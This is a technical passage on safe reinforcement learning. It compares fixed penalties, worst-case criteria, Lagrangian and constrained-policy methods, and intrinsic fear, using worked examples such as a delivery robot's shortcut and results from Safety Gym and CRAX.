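If the wheels can slip over an edge at any moment, no policy avoids failure with certainty, whatever the penalty. A penalty can at most reduce the probability of failure to its lowest possible value. In a problem with finitely many states and actions and no discounting, a large enough penalty does this. There are finitely many policies without random choices, so there is a smallest difference in risk between the safest policies and the rest. If that difference is 1 in 10,000 and taking more risk can raise the return by at most 5, any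 penalty above 50,000 is enough. If the agent can reduce the risk in ever smaller steps, for instance by choosing any speed, there may be no smallest difference, and every finite penalty may leave some avoidable risk.

Discounting can also make an agent prefer a certain failure later to a possible failure now. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of the penalty. A 40 per cent chance of failing on the next step, with no danger afterwards, counts for about 0.40. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh everything else, the agent therefore chooses the certain failure. Raising the penalty doesn't change this choice, because it scales both expected penalties equally.

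Minimising the probability of reaching an unsafe state is also an odd aim for most machines, because the agent must give up any amount of return for even the smallest reduction in risk. The safest policy for a delivery robot may be to stay on its charger. It is usually more realistic to aim for an acceptable probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines safety as avoiding the unsafe states with at least a given probability.

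A penalty is a poor tool for this third aim. Suppose a shortcut adds 10 to the return and carries a 1 per cent risk of failure, the normal route has no risk, and the owner accepts a risk of 0.5 per cent. The agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,000, which exceeds the accepted risk, and never takes it if the penalty is above 1,000, which gives up return unnecessarily. Taking the shortcut on half of all trips would meet the limit exactly and gain 5 on average, but that policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 1,000, and then so is every other mixture of the two routes. Researchers who want a particular level of risk therefore usually write it into the problem as a limit.

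### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study tasks without discounting. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state the agent starts from. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task rewards within a known range.

They relate it to two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before the agent reaches an end state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy matters for safety. For any two policies, one finds the state from which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most and notes that difference. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. According to the 2023 preprint, the reward for entering an unsafe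 state has to be below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C},

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task.

The second term comes from comparing the reward a riskier policy can gain with the penalty it can expect. If the range of rewards includes zero, a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) · D in ordinary reward over a safer one. It also raises the probability of failure by at least C, so a penalty P lowers its expected return by at least P · C relative to the safer policy. The penalty outweighs the gain if P is above (R_max − R_min) · D/C. With C = 1, this is the bound for tasks in which every outcome is certain. If the two policies closest in risk differ in their probability of failure by only 1 in 10,000, the bound is 10,000 times as large.

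The definition of C has a flaw. If two different policies are equally safe from every state, their difference in safety is zero, so C is zero and the formula has no finite value. This is very common, and happens even in a grid with two safe routes to the goal where every action has only one possible outcome, although the preprint gives C = 1 for such tasks. Comparing only policies that differ in safety would fix the definition. That is enough for the argument about how heavily to penalise risk, which only has to rule out policies riskier than the safest one.

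### The chain-walk example

The preprint's own example, the chain-walk, needs this repair too. It adds chance to the four-state task described earlier, in which the agent reaches the goal through a halfway state. From the start, one action leads to the halfway state with probability 1 − q and to the unsafe state with probability q, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. From the halfway state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Two policies that differ only in the halfway state are therefore equally safe, so C is, strictly speaking, zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count only the two policies that differ at the start, which gives C = |1 − 2q|.

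Every step has a reward of −1 except entering the unsafe state, for which the designer chooses the reward. For q below 0.5, the diameter is 2, and the formula gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2q). The two actions at the start differ only in how likely they are to lead to the halfway state rather than the unsafe state. The step to the halfway state has a reward of −1, and getting from there to the goal takes another 1/(1 − q) steps on average. The penalty therefore only needs to be above 1 + 1/(1 − q) for the agent to prefer the safer action.

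| q | C | Penalty from the formula | Enough for the example's rewards | Enough for any rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

The last column uses the rewards that most favour the riskier action, which are 0 when that action leads to the halfway state and −1 for every other step. Even with these rewards, the formula gives a larger penalty than necessary whenever q is above zero.

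The preprint's claim that every penalty below the formula's value is unsafe is therefore false in this example, even for the least favourable rewards. Those are the only rewards for which it holds in tasks where outcomes are certain. At q = 0.25, a penalty of 3 is below the formula's value of 4 but still makes the safer action optimal for every set of rewards in the range. The preprint's claim that a penalty above the formula's value is enough does hold in the example. The calculation also explains why a penalty based on the diameter alone did worst in the preprint. The diameter gives a penalty of 2, just below what the agent needs once q is above zero.

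In a 2024 workshop poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound, both derived from D and C; they no longer equate it with the formula. They also state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. This result is more believable, and it leaves the formula as a safe overestimate.

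### Estimating the penalty during training

Computing C and D directly requires knowing the outcome probabilities of every policy. The algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids this by setting the size of the penalty to the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates, or to the size of the lowest reward if that is larger. The gap takes the place of (R_max − R_min) · D, and the algorithm does not divide by C. When the agent fails by chance, the penalty lowers the estimated values of nearby states, which can lower the lowest estimate and so increase the next penalty.

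In the chain-walk with q = 0.25, this feedback would raise the penalty from 1 towards a limit of 2.33 if the values were exact at every stage. The two actions are equally good at 2.33, and the riskier one is optimal below it, so the penalty would always remain slightly too small. In practice it probably overshoots, because the algorithm keeps the most extreme estimates it has made, and errors in them can only increase the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that they found no need for an extra margin, but the guarantee they prove for the formula does not cover the estimate.

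The estimate is still used, although the formula is no longer claimed to be exact. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate and recommends it because it works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Experiments with noise

The simplest test in the 2023 experiments was the grid with a goal and a lava cell. The agent received 1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and with a fixed probability, a slip replaced its chosen action with a random one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, averaging the results over 70 runs. Without slips, a fairly small learned penalty was enough to keep failures consistently low. With more slipping, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still failed more often, because it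 started next to the lava and could slip into it whatever action it chose, so no penalty could have made the task safe.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI in which a small robot must reach a goal among hazards. The researchers changed one task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that try to keep expected cost under a limit, here set to zero. The results are averages over 10 runs with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. All three baselines earned high returns in short episodes but collided relatively often. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

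The learned penalty did better than the fixed penalty of 1 that plain TRPO received for a collision. No baseline had a larger fixed penalty, so the comparison does not show that the learned penalty is better than a well-chosen fixed one.

In a third task, with one large hazard between the robot and the goal, the researchers again compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Over five runs, the slip probability had little effect on failures or returns. The method did worse in the original version of the navigation task, where hitting a hazard does not end the episode and the agent receives the penalty at every step it spends in one. The theory does not cover this version, since it applies only to unsafe states that end the task. The agent still incurred less cost than the baselines, but it struggled to earn reward.

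The penalty is also the same for every failure, however serious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling it by severity, so that the agent is penalised less for breaking a vase than for hitting a baby. But a scaled-down penalty can be too small to minimise the risk of the lesser harm, and the agent may then accept more of that risk in return for reward.

### Return minus a weighted risk

In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki gave risk an explicit weight, β. Their method subtracts β times the risk of ending in an error state from the expected return. As García and Fernández describe it, the program records a separate signal that is 1 when the agent reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, and learns the expected discounted sum of this signal in much the same way as it learns the return.

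An agent trained on a penalised reward learns a single number, so a value of 5 could mean either a certain return of 5 or a return of 15 with a 1 per cent risk of a penalty of 1,000. A separate signal for failure lets the designer see which it is and change β accordingly. If this signal is discounted, however, it understates the probability of failures far in the future.

Other researchers subtract a different measure of risk. The best known is the variance of the return, which García and Fernández criticise for counting unexpectedly good results as risk and for underestimating rare but severe losses. Mihatsch and Neuneier instead give outcomes that are worse than expected more weight during learning than outcomes that are better. García and Fernández warn that building caution into the learned values can make the policy too pessimistic.

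*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) raises the opposite objection, that risk-sensitive methods only minimise risk and do not treat safety as a hard constraint. It cites Geibel and Wysotzki as an example and notes that they define risk by a set of states known in advance. For any finite β, a riskier policy is still preferred if its return is high enough.

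### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst possible return is highest. In the survey's example of this *worst-case criterion*, which comes from work by Heger in 1994, one policy has a certain return of 310 + 2γ, and the other has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The agent chooses the first, giving up an average gain of 1 to avoid a possible shortfall of 266. A penalty on the bad outcome could lead to the same choice, but unlike the worst-case criterion, it would require choosing a number that depends on how likely that outcome is. The penalty would have to be above 100 if the probability were 1 in 100, and above 10,000 if it were 1 in 10,000.

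Heger turned the criterion into a learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and it moves this estimate a little towards each new result. Heger's version keeps the lowest result so far:

Q̂(s, a) ← min{Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)},

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A single bad outcome lowers the estimate for good, however many good outcomes follow. The agent still has to experience the bad outcome before the rule can take it into account.

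Critics usually object that the worst-case criterion is far too pessimistic. García and Fernández cite Mihatsch and Neuneier, who point out that it gives full weight to severe events so rare that they may never happen. Gaskett tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random disturbances and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. The criterion can also fail to distinguish between actions. If every route carries some chance of a fall and all falls are equally bad, a route with a one-in-a-million risk has the same worst case as one with a one-in-two risk.

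Heger's own remedy was to ignore bad returns whose probability is below a chosen level α. This makes the agent less timid, but if α is 1 in 1,000, a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has no effect on the policy, however severe the crash.

Gaskett proposed a compromise in 2003. His rule works like ordinary Q-learning, but it moves the estimate towards

r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)],

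where β, now a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1, weights the worst next action against the best. Suppose that in a state at the edge of a cliff the best action is worth 10 and the worst, stepping over, is worth −100. With β = 0.1, the bracket comes to 9 − 10 = −1. Further from the edge, where the best action is worth 8 and the worst 6, it comes to 7.8, so the agent keeps its distance.

Gaskett's rule with β = 1 assumes average luck followed by the agent's worst choice, so it protects mainly against the agent's own mistakes. Heger's worst-case rule assumes the worst luck followed by the agent's best choice. García and Fernández describe β = 0 as ordinary Q-learning and β = 1 as the worst-case algorithm, but this difference means the second description is not quite right. If a gust of wind is equally likely to blow the agent off the cliff whatever it does, the best and worst actions may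 be worth the same, and β then makes no difference. In Gaskett's experiments, an agent with β = 0.5 and one using Heger's rule were equally pessimistic, but the first sometimes reached the goal and the other never did.

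## Setting a limit on expected cost

A warehouse owner can usually say how many crashes are acceptable more easily than how many units of reward to deduct for each crash. If the owner accepts a 0.5 per cent risk of failure per trip, the designer can set that as the limit and let the training algorithm find the matching penalty.

### The constrained problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus a cost function and a limit. The cost function c gives each transition a measure of harm, for example 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The expected cost of a policy π has the same form as its expected return:

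J_C(π) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

With J(π) for the expected return and d for the limit, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that linear programming can solve small problems of this kind exactly if the transition probabilities are known. The solution may involve choosing at random. For example, the agent might take the shortcut, which adds 10 to the return but carries a 1 per cent risk, on a random half of its trips. When the policy is a neural network and the transition probabilities are unknown, researchers need methods that approach the solution step by step.

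### The Lagrangian method

The most common method combines return and cost into one expression with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm changes the policy to make L larger and the multiplier to make L smaller. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes.
2. Measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ by λ + η × (measured cost − d), or by 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts.
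4. Update the policy to increase return minus λ times cost.

In the last step, λ is a penalty for each unit of cost. The only difference from the classical method is that the third step keeps changing λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

The shortcut shows what can go wrong. Let x be the share of trips on which the robot takes it. With cost measured in percentage points of risk, the robot gains 10x and its cost is x. The limit is 0.5. The shortcut is worth taking as long as λ is below 10, and λ = 10 corresponds to a penalty of 1,000 per failure. Suppose η = 4 and each policy update changes x by 0.1 × (10 − λ), keeping x between 0 and 1.

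Training starts with λ = 0 and a robot that always takes the shortcut. Its cost is 0.5 above the limit, so λ rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The shortcut is still the better route, so the robot keeps taking it, and λ rises by 2 in each of the next four rounds, reaching 10. The two routes are then equally good, so the policy does not change. The sixth round raises λ to 12, and the robot starts taking the shortcut less often.

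| Round | Trips by the shortcut | Risk of failure | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 1.00% | 12.0 |
| 7 | 80% | 0.80% | 13.2 |
| 8 | 48% | 0.48% | 13.1 |
| 9 | 17% | 0.17% | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| 11 | 2% | 0.02% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 23% | 0.23% | 6.8 |
| 13 | 55% | 0.55% | 7.0 |
| 14 | 85% | 0.85% | 8.4 |
| 15 | 100% | 1.00% | 10.4 |

In round 8 the risk is just below the limit, and the robot could stay there. But λ is the sum of all the earlier excesses, so it is still 13.1, and the robot keeps reducing its risk until it stops using the shortcut entirely. By the time λ falls below 10, the cost has been under the limit for three rounds, and the robot then overshoots in the other direction. In this example the swings never die out. Smaller steps make them slower but not much smaller.

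Over a full swing, the average risk is close to 0.5 per cent, because λ can return to its old value only if the excesses above the limit and the shortfalls below it cancel out. Averaged over training, the robot seems to meet its limit, but a designer who stops training in round 15 deploys a robot with twice the accepted risk.

Training with neural networks is noisier than this, but it has the same weakness. The textbook warns that a multiplier that adjusts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that adjusts too aggressively makes the policy overly cautious. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also reports that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's step size. Solving for the best multiplier exactly in each round would not help either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)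 notes that L is linear in λ for a fixed policy, so the exact solution jumps between zero and the highest allowed value as the cost crosses the limit. The paper adds a quadratic term to make the response gradual.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the swings as a control engineering problem. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess cost, which engineers call integral control. They add one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the shortcut example, the term for the current excess is enough to damp the swings. If the policy update uses λ plus four times the current excess, the share of trips by the shortcut falls to 33 per cent, climbs back to 55 per cent and then settles at 50 per cent.

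Stooke and colleagues reported the best results so far on the Safety Gym navigation tasks, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between their method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them.

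### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method lets the policy exceed the limit and corrects it afterwards. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), a method by Achiam and colleagues, tries to check each update before making it. Among the policies close to the current one, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. A policy is close if its action probabilities have an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, of at most δ from the current policy's. These policies form the *trust region*. CPO searches only this region because it estimates the new policy's return and cost from data that the old policy collected, and these estimates are reliable only if both policies visit mostly the same states.

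Achiam and colleagues prove that one such update can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one action and the old policy afterwards. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is certain to stay within the limit if the starting policy does, but they say its steps may be very small when the discount factor is close to 1. CPO is their practical approximation of this update, and they approximate CPO further for neural networks.

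CPO also uses a penalty weight internally, but it calculates a new one at every update, so it has no accumulated multiplier that could overshoot. However, if its cost estimates are always slightly too low, CPO can stay above the limit indefinitely, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured cost is above the limit.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that even the right multiplier, found by the Lagrangian method, can fail as a fixed penalty whenever the limit is above zero.

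The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or move to a failure state. If it moves, it receives a reward of 1 after one step and a penalty p after two. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may not exceed 0.01. If the agent chooses failure with probability θ, its expected return before the penalty and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The limit therefore allows θ up to 0.1, and the best policy is to choose failure with a probability of exactly 10 per cent.

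With a penalty in place of the limit, the agent maximises

0.1θ − 0.01θp = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

It always chooses failure if p is below 10 and never does if p is above 10. Never failing is safe but earns less return than the limit allows. At p = 10 the bracket is zero, so every value of θ scores the same. The policy the designer wants is then optimal, but so is a policy that always fails, which has ten times the permitted risk.

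This is consistent with the theory of constrained problems. A result called *strong duality* guarantees that there is a penalty for which at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem also solves the problem with the limit. It does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will return that policy rather than another with the same score. The shortcut robot had the same difficulty at λ = 10, where it kept taking the shortcut on every trip until the multiplier rose further.

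The example also shows that a limit on discounted risk can be lenient. The limit of 0.01 permits a 10 per cent chance of failure because failure one step in the future is discounted. The formulas also assume that the agent chooses only once. If an agent that stays put has to choose again at every step, it can choose failure with a probability of 1 in 11 each time and still have a discounted risk of exactly 0.01. It is then certain to fail eventually, on its eleventh choice on average. A designer who cares about failures at any time should therefore limit the undiscounted probability of failure.

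A limit of zero avoids the difficulty with penalties. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every run has no cost. The limit on the average thus becomes a rule that each run must stay inside the viability kernel. Inside the kernel, the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem, which has an optimal policy that never chooses at random. The penalty now only has to make unsafe actions worse than safe ones, rather than exactly equal in value, and in the example any penalty above 10 is enough.

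### Comparing the methods in experiments

Experimental papers use "penalty" for several different methods. The Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), uses "adaptive penalty coefficients" to describe Lagrangian methods. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Lagrangian methods separately from "penalty function methods", which include the algorithm P3O. But P3O also adjusts its penalty, raising it when the cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise, according to *SafeOR-Gym* (2025).

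Ray and colleagues tested no fixed penalty in Safety Gym, and the methods that outperformed CPO there were Lagrangian. Massiani and colleagues nevertheless cite Safety Gym as evidence that penalty methods outperform CPO, in support of their theorem about fixed penalties.

They compared the methods on 18 tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, and the limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. All figures are relative to PPO, a popular algorithm that is related to TRPO and ignores costs.

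| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but failed to remove most of the excess cost. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned almost no return, while CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than ordinary PPO did. Ray and colleagues were surprised, because these results contradicted the 2017 paper on CPO, of which Achiam was also the first author. They blame approximation errors in CPO, which is plausible because it has no correction for persistent errors. But they tuned each method by hand and warn that the results may not show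 the best performance of any of them.

*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, gives a similar ranking for safety, with Lagrangian methods first and CPO and its relatives second. CPO does better in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which reports results on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, again with a limit of 25. CPO's average cost at the end of training was within the limit on three tasks and between 25.1 and 33.5 on the other five. The Lagrangian version of PPO had a slightly higher return than CPO on four tasks and a lower return on the other four, including one where its return was only 240, against 1,696 for CPO and 1,810 for PPO without a limit.

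The most relevant comparison for fixed penalties is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. One of its methods, PPOCost, subtracts the costs from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps with each of ten random seeds, and called a policy safe if its cost per episode was below 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks at each level each method was safe on. The last column counts how often the method had the highest return of all safe methods.

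| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Best safe return, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost, fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| The same with the terms of Stooke and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O, adaptive penalty | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, trust region | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

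At the easiest level, the fixed penalty kept as many tasks safe as the Lagrangian method. At the harder levels, it kept only 5 of 16 tasks safe, while the Lagrangian method kept all 16 safe. This is probably because the Lagrangian method can raise its penalty weight when hazards become more numerous or harder to avoid. The Lagrangian method was also very cautious, and other safe methods usually got more reward. CPO was not tested, but FOCOPS, which also restricts policy updates to a trust region, was.

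A designer can tune a fixed penalty for each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 in each environment. Its rule for balancing return against violations selects 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another. The designer has to repeat this search whenever the task or its rewards change.

None of these rankings is final. On one CRAX task, changing a PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the return of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that with three training runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean score. Ray and colleagues had used only three runs per task. In *SteinGate* (2026), Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit for long periods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks,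 although that paper was promoting a competing method. There is fairly good evidence that an adaptive penalty is safer than an untuned fixed one, but not that any one adaptive method is best.

### A limit compared with a price

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements should be set as a limit because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The right penalty also depends on matters unrelated to safety. If deliveries become more valuable and the shortcut adds 20 to the return instead of 10, a penalty of 1,500 no longer keeps the robot off the shortcut. The limit of 0.5 per cent stays the same, and the Lagrangian method searches for the new multiplier automatically. Ray and colleagues add that reducing cost beyond a certain point is usually of no practical use. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty goes on rewarding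 every reduction.

They also object, correctly, that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, but a Lagrange multiplier doesn't either. The shortcut robot was above its limit for the first seven rounds, and the multiplier rose only because of that excess.

The more serious weakness of a limit is that it restricts an average. An agent meets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode if it makes 25 in every episode, but also if it makes none in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. *Saute RL* reports uneven costs in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. Under the method of Stooke and colleagues, the average cost per episode was 13.7, but one episode in ten cost at least 48 and one in a hundred at least 83. CPO had a higher average, 16.8, but its one-in-a-hundred figure was lower, at 73. Researchers can instead limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the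 average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. These limits still allow some failures, as does any limit above zero.

A limit also needs a cost function, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what the agent should do from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that algorithms can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also expect a cost function to be easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable argument for keeping cost and reward separate, but it doesn't answer the objection when a designer writes the cost function by hand. If the robot's sensors register collisions with shelves but not with people, the robot can hit people and still meet its limit.

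## Training without too many failures

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have failed many times along the way. The theorems about sufficient penalties describe only the optimal policy and do not bound the number of failures during training. Adaptive penalties do not prevent these failures either, as the shortcut robot, the Safety Gym tests and *SteinGate* showed. In a simulator, failures waste only computing time, but a single failure on a real helicopter can end the training.

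### Why the agent needs outside knowledge

Suppose a robot faces two identical switches, one that opens a door and one that starts a fire. The designer has set a penalty of a million for a fire, but the program subtracts it only once a fire has started. Until then, the robot cannot tell the switches apart. Whatever learning algorithm it uses, its first press has a one-half probability of starting a fire. It can avoid this risk only by pressing neither switch, but then it never opens the door.

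García and Fernández make the same argument in their survey and note that some undesirable states are traps that the agent cannot leave. They conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable states without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not come from its interaction with the system.

They add that giving the agent this knowledge only at the start is not enough. An agent that begins with good value estimates or a set of demonstrations will still explore states it knows nothing about, so it also needs guidance in those states.

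### Too few failures to learn from

Even when the owner can accept some failures, the agent learns slowly from rare ones. For example, the delivery robot gains 0.5 per trip by driving fast, at an added crash risk of 1 in 10,000. With a crash penalty of 10,000, twice what is needed to cancel that gain, driving fast loses 0.5 per trip on average. But a batch of 1,000 fast trips has a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash, and driving fast then looks better by 0.5 per trip. In a batch with one crash, it looks worse by 9.5 per trip.

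The robot needs about 160,000 fast trips, with about 16 crashes, for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Raising the penalty reduces the number of crashes needed, but even an enormous penalty leaves it at about four.

Experiments show the same difficulty. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) tested the method of Geibel and Wysotzki, which learns the risk of failure separately from the return. The agent learned the risk only after about 6,000 episodes in a pole-balancing task and about 3,000 in a helicopter simulation. In a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy, the agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk.

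### What a very large penalty does to training

A huge penalty makes each failure count for more, but it can also make the agent overreact to a single accident. Suppose that driving fast adds a crash risk of only 1 in 100,000 and gains 0.5 per trip. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the expected penalty is only 0.1 per trip, so the robot should drive fast. If the robot uses Q-learning and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, one crash lowers the estimate for driving fast by about 1,000. The robot would then need more than 70 fast trips without a crash before driving fast looked better again. If it always chooses the action with the highest estimate, it never makes those trips and so never corrects the error.

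With a neural network, the error can also spread to other states. If the penalty is 10,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the network's implied probability of failure changes the value by 10. This equals the shelf robot's reward for delivering its parcel, so small errors in estimating danger can hide the differences between good and bad ways of doing the task.

Thomas and colleagues tested different fixed penalties in their algorithm. Larger penalties substantially reduced failures during training, but the agent learned the task more slowly. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an expensive robot. However, an agent can also have a low failure count because it has stopped exploring, so the count means little without the return.

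### Dangers that a network forgets

An agent can also forget what it has learned about a danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the value of each action. An agent that stores its values in a table keeps the entry for a dangerous state even if it never returns there. A network has no separate entry for each state, so later training can overwrite what it has learned about the danger.

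Once the policy avoids a danger, fewer and fewer of the network's training examples contain it. If the program keeps only recent experience, the examples of the danger eventually drop out. The network's value estimates near the danger can then drift upwards until the policy returns there and fails again. According to Lipton and colleagues, a large penalty does not solve this, because the examples that carry the penalty drop out as well.

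A very simple game shows the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest near the right end, but going past either end means a fatal fall. A good policy moves right when the player is below some height and left when the player is above it. The DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right.

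Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The number k is the *fear radius*. Training adds three steps to ordinary Q-learning:

1. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer.
2. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, labelled 1 for danger and 0 for safe.
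3. It trains the DQN towards r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where F(s′) is the fear model's output and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Catastrophes are rare enough that the program can keep the danger buffer permanently. The designer has to choose k and λ, but doesn't have to recognise a catastrophe until after it has happened. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero in every experiment because this made training more stable.

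The fear model's output is not a true probability, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer however rare danger is. If 1 per cent of the states the agent visits lead to a catastrophe within k steps, a state with this average risk gets an output of about 0.5. In the hill game, where λ was 40, the penalty for such a state would be about 20. The penalty therefore depends on both a state's risk and how that risk compares with the average.

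In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The method also did far better than a plain DQN at balancing a pole on a cart, but only with a large enough fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. The fear radius has to be large enough to include states in the viability kernel, where the agent can still choose a safe action.

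In tests on three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe, with k = 5 and λ = 0.5. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. It also reduced the number of catastrophes in *Asteroids*, but the catastrophe rate in *Seaquest* stayed about the same. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN never reached the other side in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The *Freeway* result shows faster learning but provides little evidence about forgetting.

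These experiments do not prove that forgetting caused all the failures. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, which should have helped if forgetting were the only problem, but it did not. They suggest that the agent needs a warning some distance before the catastrophe. They report no results for a DQN with an ordinary penalty of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the fear model's memory and how much from the penalty itself.

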